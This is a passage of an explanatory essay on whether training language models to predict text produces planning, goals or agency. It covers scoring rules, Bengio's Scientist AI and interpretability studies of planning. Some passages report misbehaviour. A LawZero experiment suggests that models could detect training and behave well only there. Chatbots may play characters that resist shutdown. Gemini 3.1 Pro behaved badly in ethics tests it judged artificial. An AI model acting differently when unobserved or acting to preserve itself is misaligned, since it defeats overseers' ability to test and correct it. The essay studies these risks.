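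A self-delusion would produce the same pattern. In ordinary text, a page of wrong sums suggests a careless writer, so a good predictor should predict more wrong sums. But if the model made the errors itself, they don't show that it has to keep making them. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that models learn to continue a text in the most likely way. However, most of the models they tested had received further training, and the experiment can't rule out other reasons why errors in a text might be distracting.

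Other results suggest that models rely too much on their own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most of the models it tested failed to correct errors in their own output, but could correct the same errors when they came from somebody else. Recognising an error also doesn't always stop it from hurting a model's performance. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models saw a wrong attempt at a puzzle in which the player has to make 24 from a set of numbers. Even when GPT-OSS-20B had correctly judged the attempt to be wrong, it did much worse than when it had seen no attempt. Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than without the attempt.

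Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained models on text containing artificial mistakes followed by corrections, and found that this did little to improve self-correction, even on simple tasks. The models often repeated their own mistakes even after detecting them. The artificial mistakes differed from the ones the models made, and Wu and colleagues think this helps explain why reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on its own output, has worked better.

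Lacking practice on unfamiliar mistakes and treating one's own choice as evidence are separate problems, because a model that had seen every possible text could still be misled about the prize. But both arise because pretraining uses text that others have already written, so the model never has to continue from its own output. In reinforcement learning, the model's own words become part of the history, and its score depends on what they lead to.

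## Does the pursuit of better prediction lead to agency?

Someone who can act can predict some texts better than someone who can only read. In 2023 two writers using the names Max H and nostalgebraist argued online about an example. In the example text, the author says they have just made up a random password, memorised it and hashed it. They give the hash and then ask for a plausible guess at the password, so the next tokens should be that guess.

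Max H pointed out that the best guess is a string that has this hash. A person could find one by trying strings on a computer, forcing the author to reveal the answer, or paying the author five dollars for it. Max H concluded that if language models never find such strategies, however large they grow, they can't reach human level on their own. In this view, agency is an ordinary part of human intelligence, rather than something that appears only in machines far smarter than people.

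nostalgebraist replied that a language model has to answer at once, because the next token comes straight after the question. Max H seemed to imagine a side channel in which the model could do other things before it answered. nostalgebraist added that training doesn't reward a model for steering a text somewhere easier to predict. A model that was told it had such a side channel could probably suggest plans like Max H's, but that isn't the situation a model is in when it predicts text.

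Max H answered that the missing side channel was the point. Someone could build a predictor that consults a more capable agent, even a human, before it gives each probability. It would be much slower, but its loss would be lower by the original measure.

The size of the gain depends on the password. Suppose it consists of random digits and the predictor knows how many there are:

| | 8 digits | 16 digits |
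|---|---|---|
| Possible passwords | 100 million | 10 million billion |
| Loss if the predictor can't use the hash | 26.6 bits | 53.2 bits |
| Time to try them all at a billion hashes a second | 0.1 seconds | 116 days |

A single pass through a network can't run either search, because it has no loop in which to try one candidate after another. So Max H is right that a system free to act could reach a lower loss, and nostalgebraist is right about what pretraining requires of a network. Max H also guessed in 2023 that a language model running in a loop with tools would probably fail the test. That guess is out of date, because such systems can now write and run the search program for 8 digits.

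The example mixes three abilities that relate to agency in different ways. Trying every password takes more computation, while paying the author is a way to gather information. A predictor might also change the outcome, for instance by persuading the author to publish an easier password.

### Thinking before each token

A calculator does a lot of computation without choosing anything for its effects on the world. But several groups have given language models more computation by letting them write out thoughts before predicting, and have used reinforcement learning to improve those thoughts.

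In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on ordinary web text. After every token, the model wrote several short thoughts, and a small added network set how much each thought affected the prediction. Training rewarded a thought if it made the next few tokens of the real text more probable than the other thoughts did on average. The thoughts helped most with tokens that were hard to predict. The model's score rose from 5.9 to 10.9 per cent on school mathematics problems and from 36.3 to 47.2 per cent on common-sense questions, without training on either test. Longer thoughts brought larger gains.

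Zelikman and colleagues note that writing out thoughts would not help a model that already had the right probabilities. It helps real models because a network can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass, and writing splits a hard computation into steps.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, used a simpler reward. Their model reasoned at length before predicting the next token, and received a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 otherwise. They trained it on the solutions to 4,428 competition mathematics problems, leaving out tokens that were easy to guess. The table shows how often the model predicted the next token correctly in 200 new examples. The original model was fairly uncertain even about the "easy" tokens in the table.

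| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering at once, before this training | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Thinking first, before this training | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Thinking first, after this training | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

The original model could reason about mathematics problems, but its reasoning barely helped it predict tokens until it was trained on that task. After training, it matched a model more than twice its size that predicted without reasoning first. However, this reward doesn't encourage accurate probabilities. If "steps" comes next 60 per cent of the time and "examples" 40 per cent, the model gets the most reward by always predicting "steps".

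Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, kept closer to the prediction loss. Their reward for a thought c before a token x is

r = log p(x | earlier text, c) − log p̄(x | earlier text),

where p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the network that doesn't think. A thought that raises the probability of the true token from 0.25 to 0.5 earns 1 bit, and one that lowers it earns a negative reward. The expected reward is exactly the amount by which thinking lowers the loss compared with the copy.

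The method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter base model's average on a set of mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0 per cent, compared with 30.9 per cent after more ordinary pretraining on the same text. After all the versions went through the same later training, the averages were 42.5 per cent with the method and 39.9 per cent with the extra pretraining. On a model with 12 billion parameters, the overall average rose from 42.8 to 61.3 per cent. The lead in science shrank from about 23 points to 6 after later training, so that training would have supplied much of the gain anyway.

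These thoughts resemble actions in that reinforcement learning selects them for their effects. But they affect only the network's own predictions, not the text it has to predict. Training for better prediction therefore rewards a kind of planning about how to think, but not influence on the world. The thoughts also need not remain separate outputs. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) describes training in stages, after which the model predicts in the ordinary way, without writing any thoughts.

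Writing out its thoughts wouldn't help a model much with the password. A model that produced a hundred tokens a second, and somehow tested one candidate with each, would need more than 11 days to try every 8-digit password and about 3 million years to try every 16-digit one. It would do far better to run a program, which means acting on a computer outside itself.

### Finding things out

Paying the author five dollars for a 16-digit password would save the same 53 bits as the 116-day search, and much sooner. If the password were far longer, no feasible search would find it, and the predictor would have to get it from somebody who knew it. No amount of computation is enough to answer most questions about recent events. For example, a model whose text stops the day before a match can't work out who won, however long it computes.

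Suppose two teams are evenly matched, so a predictor has an expected loss of 1 bit when predicting the winner's name. The predictor can read one page before predicting. The sports page shows the result 95% of the time, so reading it reduces the expected loss by 0.95 bits. The weather page shows whether it rained, which shifts the odds to 60 to 40 in favor of one team or the other and reduces the expected loss by only 0.03 bits.

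If a program fetches the sports page before every question about sport, the predictor only has to use what it receives. But suppose the system itself compares how much the sports page and the weather page would each improve its prediction. If it picks the sports page, and would pick the weather page if the results were printed there instead, it is choosing an output for its effects. This is a mild form of agency, because the choice changes what the system knows but not the result of the match, which is already over.

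Gathering information isn't always so harmless, because the information may cost money, or the only person who has it may not want to share it. Money, computers and access would help with almost any question, so a system that was free to act and rewarded for its accuracy would have a reason to acquire them. Max H's argument is most convincing here. But pretraining provides neither the freedom nor the reward, because the network receives a stretch of text and has no way to get anything else. Developers would have to give the system a way to act and then train it on how well it used that ability.

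### Nothing to gain from steering a fixed text

A predictor might also lower its loss by making the world easier to predict, but pretraining doesn't reward this because developers fix the text beforehand. The network's prediction doesn't change which token comes next, and the network makes its next prediction from the actual text.

Suppose half of all stories end at a certain point, and the other half continue with a sentence that adds 3 bits to a predictor's loss. A predictor that gives the ending its correct probability of 0.5 loses 1 bit on whether the story ends and an average of 1.5 bits on the sentence, for a total of 2.5 bits. Another predictor tries to steer away from the difficult sentence by giving the ending a probability of 0.9. It loses an average of 1.74 bits on whether the story ends, and because its prediction doesn't change the text, the sentence still follows half the time,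 which brings its total to 3.24 bits.

The result would be different if the predictor's own choices became the text, because it could then end every story immediately and have no loss.

Training rewards a network for preparing for later tokens. A transformer can compute something at one token that only becomes useful several words later, and it may predict the present token slightly worse as a result. But this only passes information forward inside the network and doesn't change the text. The lack of a reward for steering the text doesn't rule out a trained network that tries to steer it, since training can produce behavior it didn't specifically reward.

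### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Outside pretraining, people read predictions and react to them. For example, a forecast of a bank's collapse may cause customers to withdraw their money. Researchers call this performative prediction. The theory of how to score forecasters mostly ignores it. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), a 1956 paper explicitly stated the assumption that nobody involved can influence the predicted event.

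Abram Demski explored what happens without this assumption in a 2019 parable about an imaginary machine, the Predict-O-Matic, whose predictions might be self-fulfilling. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that by default the machine wouldn't aim for self-fulfilling predictions. Its world model might include a Predict-O-Matic that seems to make accurate predictions, but only as one more object in the world. Unless the machine treated that object specially, as itself, it would have no reason to choose predictions for their effects.

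The reply works against deliberate manipulation, but predictions can become self-fulfilling without it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run. Readers react, and the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

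A forecast p is accurate if f(p) = p, which holds at 10, 60 and 90 per cent, called the fixed points. Suppose the newspaper keeps retraining its AI to report how often runs followed its last forecast. If the first forecast is 50 per cent, the true chance of a run is 47.6 per cent, so the next forecast is lower, and over many rounds the forecasts fall towards 10 per cent. If the first forecast is 70 per cent, the true chance is 71.8 per cent, and the forecasts rise towards 90 per cent. The first forecast therefore determines how likely the bank is to face a run, although the system has no preference for either result.

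A system that knows how readers will react, and picks the forecast with the best expected score, behaves differently and may not be accurate. The prediction loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster that can't influence the event does best by reporting its true beliefs. But when the forecast affects the event, the forecaster can improve its expected score either by being accurate or by making the event more certain.

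Suppose the true probability is 0.3 + 0.5p, so that 60 per cent is the only accurate forecast. Another proper rule, the quadratic score, takes away (1 − p)² from 1 if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. Here the expected score works out as 0.7 + 0.1p, so the forecaster does best by announcing certainty:

| Announced probability | True probability that results | Quadratic score (higher is better) | Prediction loss (lower is better) |
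|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.76 | 0.971 bits |
| 82% | 71% | 0.78 | 0.921 bits |
| 100% | 80% | 0.80 | Infinite |

The prediction loss penalises false certainty more heavily, so the best-scoring forecast under it is about 82 per cent. That forecast is still wrong by 11 points, and it makes the event more likely than an accurate forecast would. In the bank example, a forecaster judged by the quadratic score would score best by announcing that a run is certain, which would make the true probability 94.6 per cent.

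Oesterheld and colleagues proved that cases like this exist for every strictly proper rule, meaning one under which only an honest report gets the best expected score when forecasts have no influence. They also showed that if the world's reaction varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, except perhaps at the extremes. In 948 simulated worlds with five possible outcomes, the average distance between announced and true probabilities was 0.10. For yes-or-no questions, a rule can be designed to keep the error arbitrarily small, but it makes the stakes extremely uneven. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. No rule can keep the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found the same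 incentive to manipulate in a model of yes-or-no forecasts and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it.

An earlier version of the result, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, concludes that such forecasters "essentially act like agents". They meet the definition of agency used here because they choose between forecasts partly by what each would do to the world, and their only goal is better prediction. So Max H was right that pursuing a lower loss can require agency, provided that the predictor can affect what it predicts and something selects its outputs based partly on those effects.

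Ordinary training doesn't reward a forecast for influencing what it predicts. When the newspaper retrains its AI on the runs that followed its last forecast, it treats those runs as given and adjusts the AI toward the forecast that would have matched them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, this and several related methods lead to fixed points or close to them, with no built-in preference for one over another. A company could still reintroduce the preference by accident if it published forecasts from a thousand networks and kept whichever network scored best. It would then be selecting partly for influence, even if each network had learned only from fixed text.

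### Building a predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to use this difference to build very capable AI that has no goals. The proposal, called Scientist AI, appeared in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to develop it. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes agency as depending on intelligence, goals and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. LawZero plans to increase intelligence while limiting goals and affordances.

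In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed version. They see two sources of unwanted goals in current models. Pretraining on human text plausibly teaches a model to imitate human drives, including self-preservation. Reinforcement learning from people's ratings then rewards answers for their effects on the raters.

Their remedy begins with a separate process that would rewrite each source before training to distinguish "someone claimed that X" from "X". A case note from 1750 would become a record that a certain doctor blamed black bile for an illness. The Scientist AI could then treat the cause of the illness as a separate question about the world, and use the doctor's claim only as evidence. It would likewise treat a sentence in which somebody wants power as something to explain.

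The central network, called the Predictor, would estimate the probability of such statements given all the data. It could answer immediately or average over explanations proposed by another component, just as a proof sketch can make a mathematician more confident in a theorem. Its training would depend only on a fixed dataset and its starting assumptions. The effects of its published answers would never influence its training or the choice of later versions. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance, and it rules out both the self-interested forecaster and the company that keeps the most influential of its thousand networks.

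People would use the Predictor through ordinary code that they can inspect. Before releasing an answer, the code would query the Predictor for the probability of harm with and without the release. If the probability were 1 per cent without it and 4 per cent with it, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 4.1. A guardrail that allowed the odds to double at most would block the answer.

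LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the main result as a mathematical argument that training would be extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions to get past the guardrail. If a disaster required 50 particular errors, and each independently had a one in ten chance, the chance of all 50 would be 1 in 10⁵⁰.

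But errors with a common cause aren't independent. To predict schemers well, the Predictor needs a good model of scheming, and if that model came to control its answers, a single fault could produce all 50 errors. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. Rarity alone doesn't rule them out, because accurate predictors are also exceedingly rare and training finds them. The argument also requires that nothing in training pushes towards the dangerous predictors. Consequence invariance removes the obvious push, and Bengio and colleagues assume that any remaining link between what training favours and what is dangerous is accidental and weak. They propose experiments to test their assumptions.

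The system is at an early stage. The whole design depends on rewriting the data, but Bengio and colleagues state only what the rewriting has to achieve and give no finished algorithm for it. In late July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a gift of computing resources from NVIDIA, which it said would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale.

In another LawZero experiment, researchers disturbed the activity of open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence, either by switching off part of that activity or by adding random noise. The models could identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to distinguish the two disturbances. Developers have used the switching-off method during training, so a model might detect training from its effects. A dangerous model could then behave well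 in training and differently afterwards, though the experiment didn't find any model doing so.

Some critics doubt that the Scientist AI could check the requests and actions of more powerful agents, as LawZero intends. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful system. The paper also raises the question of why anyone would still use the untrusted system if the Scientist AI were equally capable. One answer is that the agent has abilities that the Scientist AI's designers left out. A guardrail could also block whatever it couldn't assess, but it would then block many harmless requests. Other critics expect the technology to arrive too late to matter, given how fast the leading companies are moving.

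*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the consequences of the proposal's success haven't been thought through, and questions how a system could predict the world without modelling itself. The 2025 proposal said the Scientist AI would have no awareness of its own situation, but in the 2026 version the Predictor forecasts the effects of its own answers, which the guardrail requires. This brings back the problem of the bank, where forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent would both be accurate. Nothing would lead a Predictor with no stake in the outcome to give the forecast that saves the bank. The guardrail could withhold the more harmful forecast, but only if someone had listed bank runs among the harms.

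Somebody could also turn the Predictor into an agent with a short program that lists possible actions, uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve some aim, and carries out the best one. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees don't rule this out and don't cover deliberate misuse, and LawZero is working on agents built around the Predictor. The design moves the pursuit of goals into code that people can read. If somebody gave the system the hash and asked for the password, the Predictor alone would incur the 53-bit loss like any other network. The surrounding code could run the 116-day search, and the guardrail would then have to assess whether handing over the password would do harm.

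## Do trained text predictors plan and pursue goals?

LawZero's design rests partly on the worry that pretraining on human text teaches a model human drives. To check this in a real model, researchers have to separate three abilities. The first is planning a text, as a novelist does when she plants a clue in chapter two because of what happens in chapter twenty. The second is representing a writer's goal, as a reader does when he notices that a letter is meant to sell a car, without wanting to sell anything himself. The third is having a goal of its own, which would lead the model to choose its words for their effects, regardless of whose writing it was predicting.

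| What a model might do | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Plan a text | Editing its representation of a later word changes the words that lead up to it |
| Represent a writer's goal | Editing that representation changes the text to what a writer with a different goal would produce |
| Have a goal of its own | Its outputs favour the same outcome whoever is supposed to be writing, and change if they stop affecting that outcome |

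### How later tokens shape earlier computation

The loss on each prediction depends only on the next token, so training might seem to give a network no reason to look further ahead. But a transformer's later predictions draw on the lists of numbers it computed at earlier tokens. If computing something different at the third token would have lowered the loss on the tenth, training adjusts the parameters in that direction. With ℓⱼ for the loss at position j and n for the last position, training adjusts what the network computes at position i to reduce

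ℓᵢ + ℓᵢ₊₁ + … + ℓₙ,

and not just ℓᵢ.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked how much networks use this opportunity. A network might compute something at one token only because it will help later, which they call pre-caching. Or the computations that help predict the next token might also happen to help with later ones, which they call breadcrumbs. To tell these apart, they trained "myopic" networks, whose training ignored each computation's effect on later losses. These networks could still read their earlier activity, but training never shaped that activity for later use.

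In an artificial task, the networks received a random number x at each position and usually had to repeat it, but occasionally had to give the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it does better if it computes each one in advance. When the sum came up only 1 per cent of the time, any given sine had less than a 10 per cent chance of ever being useful. Probes showed that the ordinary network computed every sine anyway. Its loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

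Ordinary text gave a different result. The researchers trained networks with the design of GPT-2 and 124 million parameters:

| Network | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Unable to use its activity at earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopic network kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of using earlier activity, so breadcrumbs explain most of that benefit at this size. In Pythia, a family of base models, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size, up to the largest model tested (2.8 billion parameters). However, the researchers started from Pythia models that had already been trained the ordinary way, so part of the gap may reflect how much the larger ones had to unlearn.

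A network can prepare for later tokens without planning a text. For example, a network that detects early on that a sentence is a question will predict the question mark better, but it doesn't have to choose any word in order to reach the question mark.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word. The same representation must also cause it to write a context that suits the word. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from naming the city. But the model would write "is" next even without that representation, so this doesn't count as planning.

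The best-known positive result comes from Anthropic researchers, who studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second line, but they found features for "rabbit" already active at the line break, before it began that line.

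The researchers then edited the model's activity at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. When they added features for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". Across 25 poems, adding a planned word made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time. The edits also changed the structure of the line, so the result meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. But Claude 3.5 Haiku had gone through much training beyond text prediction, so the experiment can't show at which stage it learned to plan.

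Prediction alone might teach a model to plan ahead. A human poet who has settled on "rabbit" picks earlier words that lead to it, so a predictor that guesses the rhyme will also predict those earlier words better. The same is true on a smaller scale of the choice between "a" and "an". If 70 per cent of writers continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" and 30 per cent with "a bookkeeper", the right probability for "an" is 0.7. The most general way to find that probability is to work out which noun is coming.

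Hanna and Ameisen tested this in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. The researchers found features for the coming noun, such as "accountant", that raised the probability of "an". Switching these features off made "an" less likely. Strengthening them fivefold helped models that had chosen the wrong article, so even the middle-sized models had the beginnings of the mechanism.

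These models planned much less in couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, and when the researchers swapped in features for a different sound, it ended on the new sound about 40 per cent of the time. But the words in between didn't prepare for the new rhyme. The model could end its original line on the new sound just as often as the line it had written under the edit. It seemed to begin the line with little planning and retrieve the sound it had to match only after detecting that the end was near. There were some exceptions over short distances, such as writing "in the" to set up "night".

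*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In all three, probes could read more about a couplet's coming rhyme from larger models' activity at the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched rhymes up to 63 per cent of the time. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, because they took the sound directly from the last word of the first line.

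So a model can rhyme well without having settled on a rhyme at the line break, as some models in the comparison did, including the largest. The Gemma figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with results ranging from 40 to 90 per cent. The test also measured only the final rhyme, so it doesn't show that Gemma adapted the rest of the line.

Hanna and Ameisen give another case in which probes alone would have been misleading. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In some models, a probe on the activity at the end of the prompt could predict the animal fairly well. But when they replaced that activity with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model wrote the different animal less than 10 per cent of the time.

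Most of this work used models with training beyond prediction, but Hanna and Ameisen compared Qwen-3's base models with the finished versions. The base models were slightly better at choosing "an", which is strong evidence that pretraining can teach a model to choose one word to suit the next. They were much worse at sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the verb must agree with the answer to a sum. They could work out that one dog remained, but tended to write "are" before it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that its measures of planning rose with model size and with instruction tuning (further training on following requests). It also found some planning in the smallest models it tested, so there is no clear size below which planning is absent.

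### A path that next-token training fails to find

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a puzzle in which looking ahead is essential, and found that training on correct next tokens could fail to teach it. Several separate paths lead away from a starting point, and the network has to write out the one that reaches a given goal. In this small version, the starting point is 5, the goal is 4, and the prompt lists the links in random order:

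2→9, 5→3, 7→4, 5→8, 3→7, 8→2.

The answer is 5, 3, 7, 4. It is easy to find by working backwards, because the only link into 4 comes from 7, the only link into 7 comes from 3, and the only link into 3 comes from 5, the start. A network that worked backwards internally could then write the path forwards.

During training, however, the network sees the correct answer up to the token it has to predict:

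| Token to predict | Answer so far | What the network can do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | Nothing simple, because links lead from 5 to both 3 and 8 |
| 7 | 5, 3 | Copy the end of the only link from 3 |
| 4 | 5, 3, 7 | Copy the end of the only link from 7 |

The network quickly learns to copy the next link, which removes all the loss except on the first step, where it has to guess. With two paths, the remaining loss is 1 bit per puzzle. Solving the first step would therefore reduce the loss a lot, whereas solving Sutskever's detective novel would reduce it only slightly. But a partial solution doesn't reduce the loss at all. If the network has learned to get from 4 back to 7, but not from 7 back to 3, its guess about the first step is still no better than chance.

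Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks on 200,000 such puzzles until they fitted the training examples perfectly. On new puzzles of the same shape, the networks chose the right path about as often as random guessing would, or half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. This was true of Mamba networks and of transformers, including a pretrained version of GPT-2. When the researchers forced a network to start down a random path, it followed that path to the end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

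This differs from LeCun's objection that errors accumulate as a model writes. The networks failed at the first choice because they had not learned to predict it. A perfect predictor would have had no loss. The same kinds of network could learn the puzzle when the answers ran backwards from the goal, so the solution was not too complicated for them.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suggested, but didn't test, that the same thing could happen with stories. A network might learn to predict how a conflict ends from the backstory, and so never learn to plan a backstory that makes the ending possible.

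Networks can learn to solve the puzzle with several changes to their training. Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the correct answer from the network during training, so that it had to predict the whole path from the prompt, and this worked on some of the easier graphs. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained networks to predict the token after next as well as the next one. With two paths of five points each, accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent. The extra prediction trains the network to use the goal before it writes the first step, so it can trace the links backwards from there. On a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, predicting seven tokens at once raised accuracy from 10 to 87 per cent. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100 per cent accuracy on every shape of path puzzle tested,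 using networks that also learn to predict their own next internal state.

Frydenlund (2025) showed in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* that small networks can learn small versions of the puzzle by ordinary next-token prediction when the training includes easier cases. The results above therefore don't mean that next-token prediction has to be replaced. In the example above, one could sometimes ask for the path to 3 or 7 instead of 4. Finding the path to 3 takes one step backwards, to 7 two, and to 4 three, so the network can learn the search one step at a time. Randomly hiding parts of the correct answer also helped.

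Frydenlund's results refute the claim that next-token prediction can't teach this puzzle at all. But the methods worked less well as the number or length of the paths grew, so the results don't show that next-token prediction is a good way to teach long searches. Frydenlund also doubts that the puzzle is mainly about planning. In one test, networks could list the first and last point of every path but couldn't match them up, even though matching them involves no choice between paths.

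Ordinary text is more like Frydenlund's training than the original puzzle, because it contains cases of every length. Choosing "an" before "accountant" requires looking one word ahead, "in the night" requires two or three, and a rhyme may require eight. This could explain why the Qwen models could plan an article such as "an" but rarely a line. Hanna and Ameisen offer a related explanation. Planning is hard to learn, so networks may learn it only after exhausting simpler ways to lower the loss. And if a network fails to predict "an" during pretraining, the text supplies the word anyway, so the network never has to continue from its own mistake.

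### Predicting people who have goals

People write to sell, comfort, confess or win arguments, and a predictor can lower its loss by inferring the writer's purpose. Suppose half of a restaurant's reviews come from its owner, who praises every dish, and half from diners, who praise each dish with a probability of 0.5. A predictor that ignores who is writing gives praise a probability of 0.75 and has an average loss of 0.81 bits per dish. A better predictor uses the review of the first dish to predict the review of the second. If the first dish is praised, the writer is the owner with a probability of two thirds, so the predictor raises the probability of further praise to 0.83. If the first dish is criticized, the writer must be a diner, so it lowers the probability to 0.5. Its average loss on the second dish is 0.74 bits. Representing the owner's wish to fill the restaurant lowers the predictor's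 loss, but nothing in the calculation gives the predictor that wish.

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, developed this idea in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). He argued that a model trained on documents by many authors can infer the beliefs and goals of whoever wrote the current document and continue the text accordingly. The training text as a whole has no consistent point of view because its authors contradict one another, but a single document usually has one. The early OpenAI network that tracked whether an Amazon review was favourable fits this account. Its makers could make it write favourable or unfavourable reviews by fixing the value of the unit that tracked this. Changing the unit changed the text, which is good evidence that a pure text predictor can represent what a writer is trying to convey and use it.

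The pseudonymous writer janus put forward a similar but broader view in the 2022 essay *Simulators*. The essay compares a model such as GPT-3 to the laws of physics, which determine how a chess player's body moves but aren't directed at either player winning. In the same way, janus argued, a model produces characters who may have goals, while the model itself only predicts how the text would continue. In one anecdote, a user got a poor answer to a question, then asked the model how a very intelligent AI would answer it and got a good one. The model had the ability all along, but the first prompt hadn't led it to produce a character who would use it.

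Murray Shanahan, a cognitive scientist at Imperial College London, and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They used the example of Twenty Questions. A chatbot with no hidden notes can't store a choice of object, so if a player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. They concluded that the chatbot keeps open a range of characters consistent with the conversation instead of committing to one. They would say that a chatbot that says it wants to survive is playing a character who wants to survive.

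They didn't find this reassuring. If a chatbot can send emails or move money, playing a character who will do anything to survive can cause harm, whether or not the model itself wants to survive. For the people affected, how reliably the character appears matters more than whether the goal belongs to the character or the model.

### What the training objective leaves open

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in 2026 that a system trained only to predict can do more than predict. He was answering people who draw a stronger conclusion from these accounts, that prediction must be all that goes on inside because training rewarded nothing else. In his comparison between training and evolution, a monk can use a brain that evolved for reproduction to decide on a life of celibacy. Similarly, a child learns to add partly because addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three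 plus three is", but doesn't have to think about the teacher's next word when adding.

The argument rules out inferring, from the fact that a model was trained to predict, either that it has no goals or that it must have the goal of predicting well. The comparison with people is also only weak evidence that prediction produces goals. Human brains learn from prediction, but evolution selected them for what their bodies did. Pretraining selects a network only for the probabilities it assigns to text, and because the text is fixed, the network can't be rewarded for influencing it.

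A 2026 AI safety proposal offers a possible explanation of how a predictor could still become something like an agent. Once a model runs a computer or talks to people, its outputs change what it reads next, so it has to predict itself to predict well. The people it deals with also form expectations about it, so it needs a model of what they think of it, much as a chess player hiding a blunder has to consider what the opponent is thinking.

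On this view, an action is a belief that comes true because a system holds it. For example, somebody who believes "I will pick up that glass" usually picks it up. A goal is something that the system expects to happen and that depends on its actions. "I will be hydrated" counts as a goal, but "the sun will rise" doesn't, because the sun will rise whatever the system does. The system doesn't need a reward or a list of preferences to have a goal. One acknowledged limitation is that the proposal can't yet handle long-term goals that seem unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal.

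The definition of a goal is also too broad. The newspaper's AI whose forecast of a bank run settled at 90 per cent expected a run, and the run depended on its forecast. The definition would therefore count the run as one of the AI's goals. But the AI had no preference for a run, and although its prediction was self-fulfilling, it didn't choose that prediction for its effect.

Supporters point to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often recognised that a test of its ethics was artificial and behaved badly anyway. It was more likely to behave badly when it thought the situation was a puzzle or a simulation than when it thought it was a trap. They suggest that the model was producing whatever fitted the scene best. But a system with stable goals might also behave badly in what it took for a game, because its actions would have no real consequences. Gemini has also had extensive training beyond prediction,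 so its behaviour is weak evidence of what prediction alone produces.

### An experiment that could separate these views

The accounts predict so much of the same behaviour that we can't choose between them using ordinary conversations. A useful experiment would separately vary the character, the model's description of itself, and the effects of its words.

Suppose researchers ask a base model to continue many unrelated texts, such as a gardener's diary, instructions for a tax form and a scene from a play. Above each text, they add a technical note that its writer never saw. In half the cases, the note says that a certain program will keep running if the continuation mentions roses. In the other half, it says that the program will stop if roses are mentioned. A good predictor of the diary should ignore the note, because the gardener couldn't have read it.

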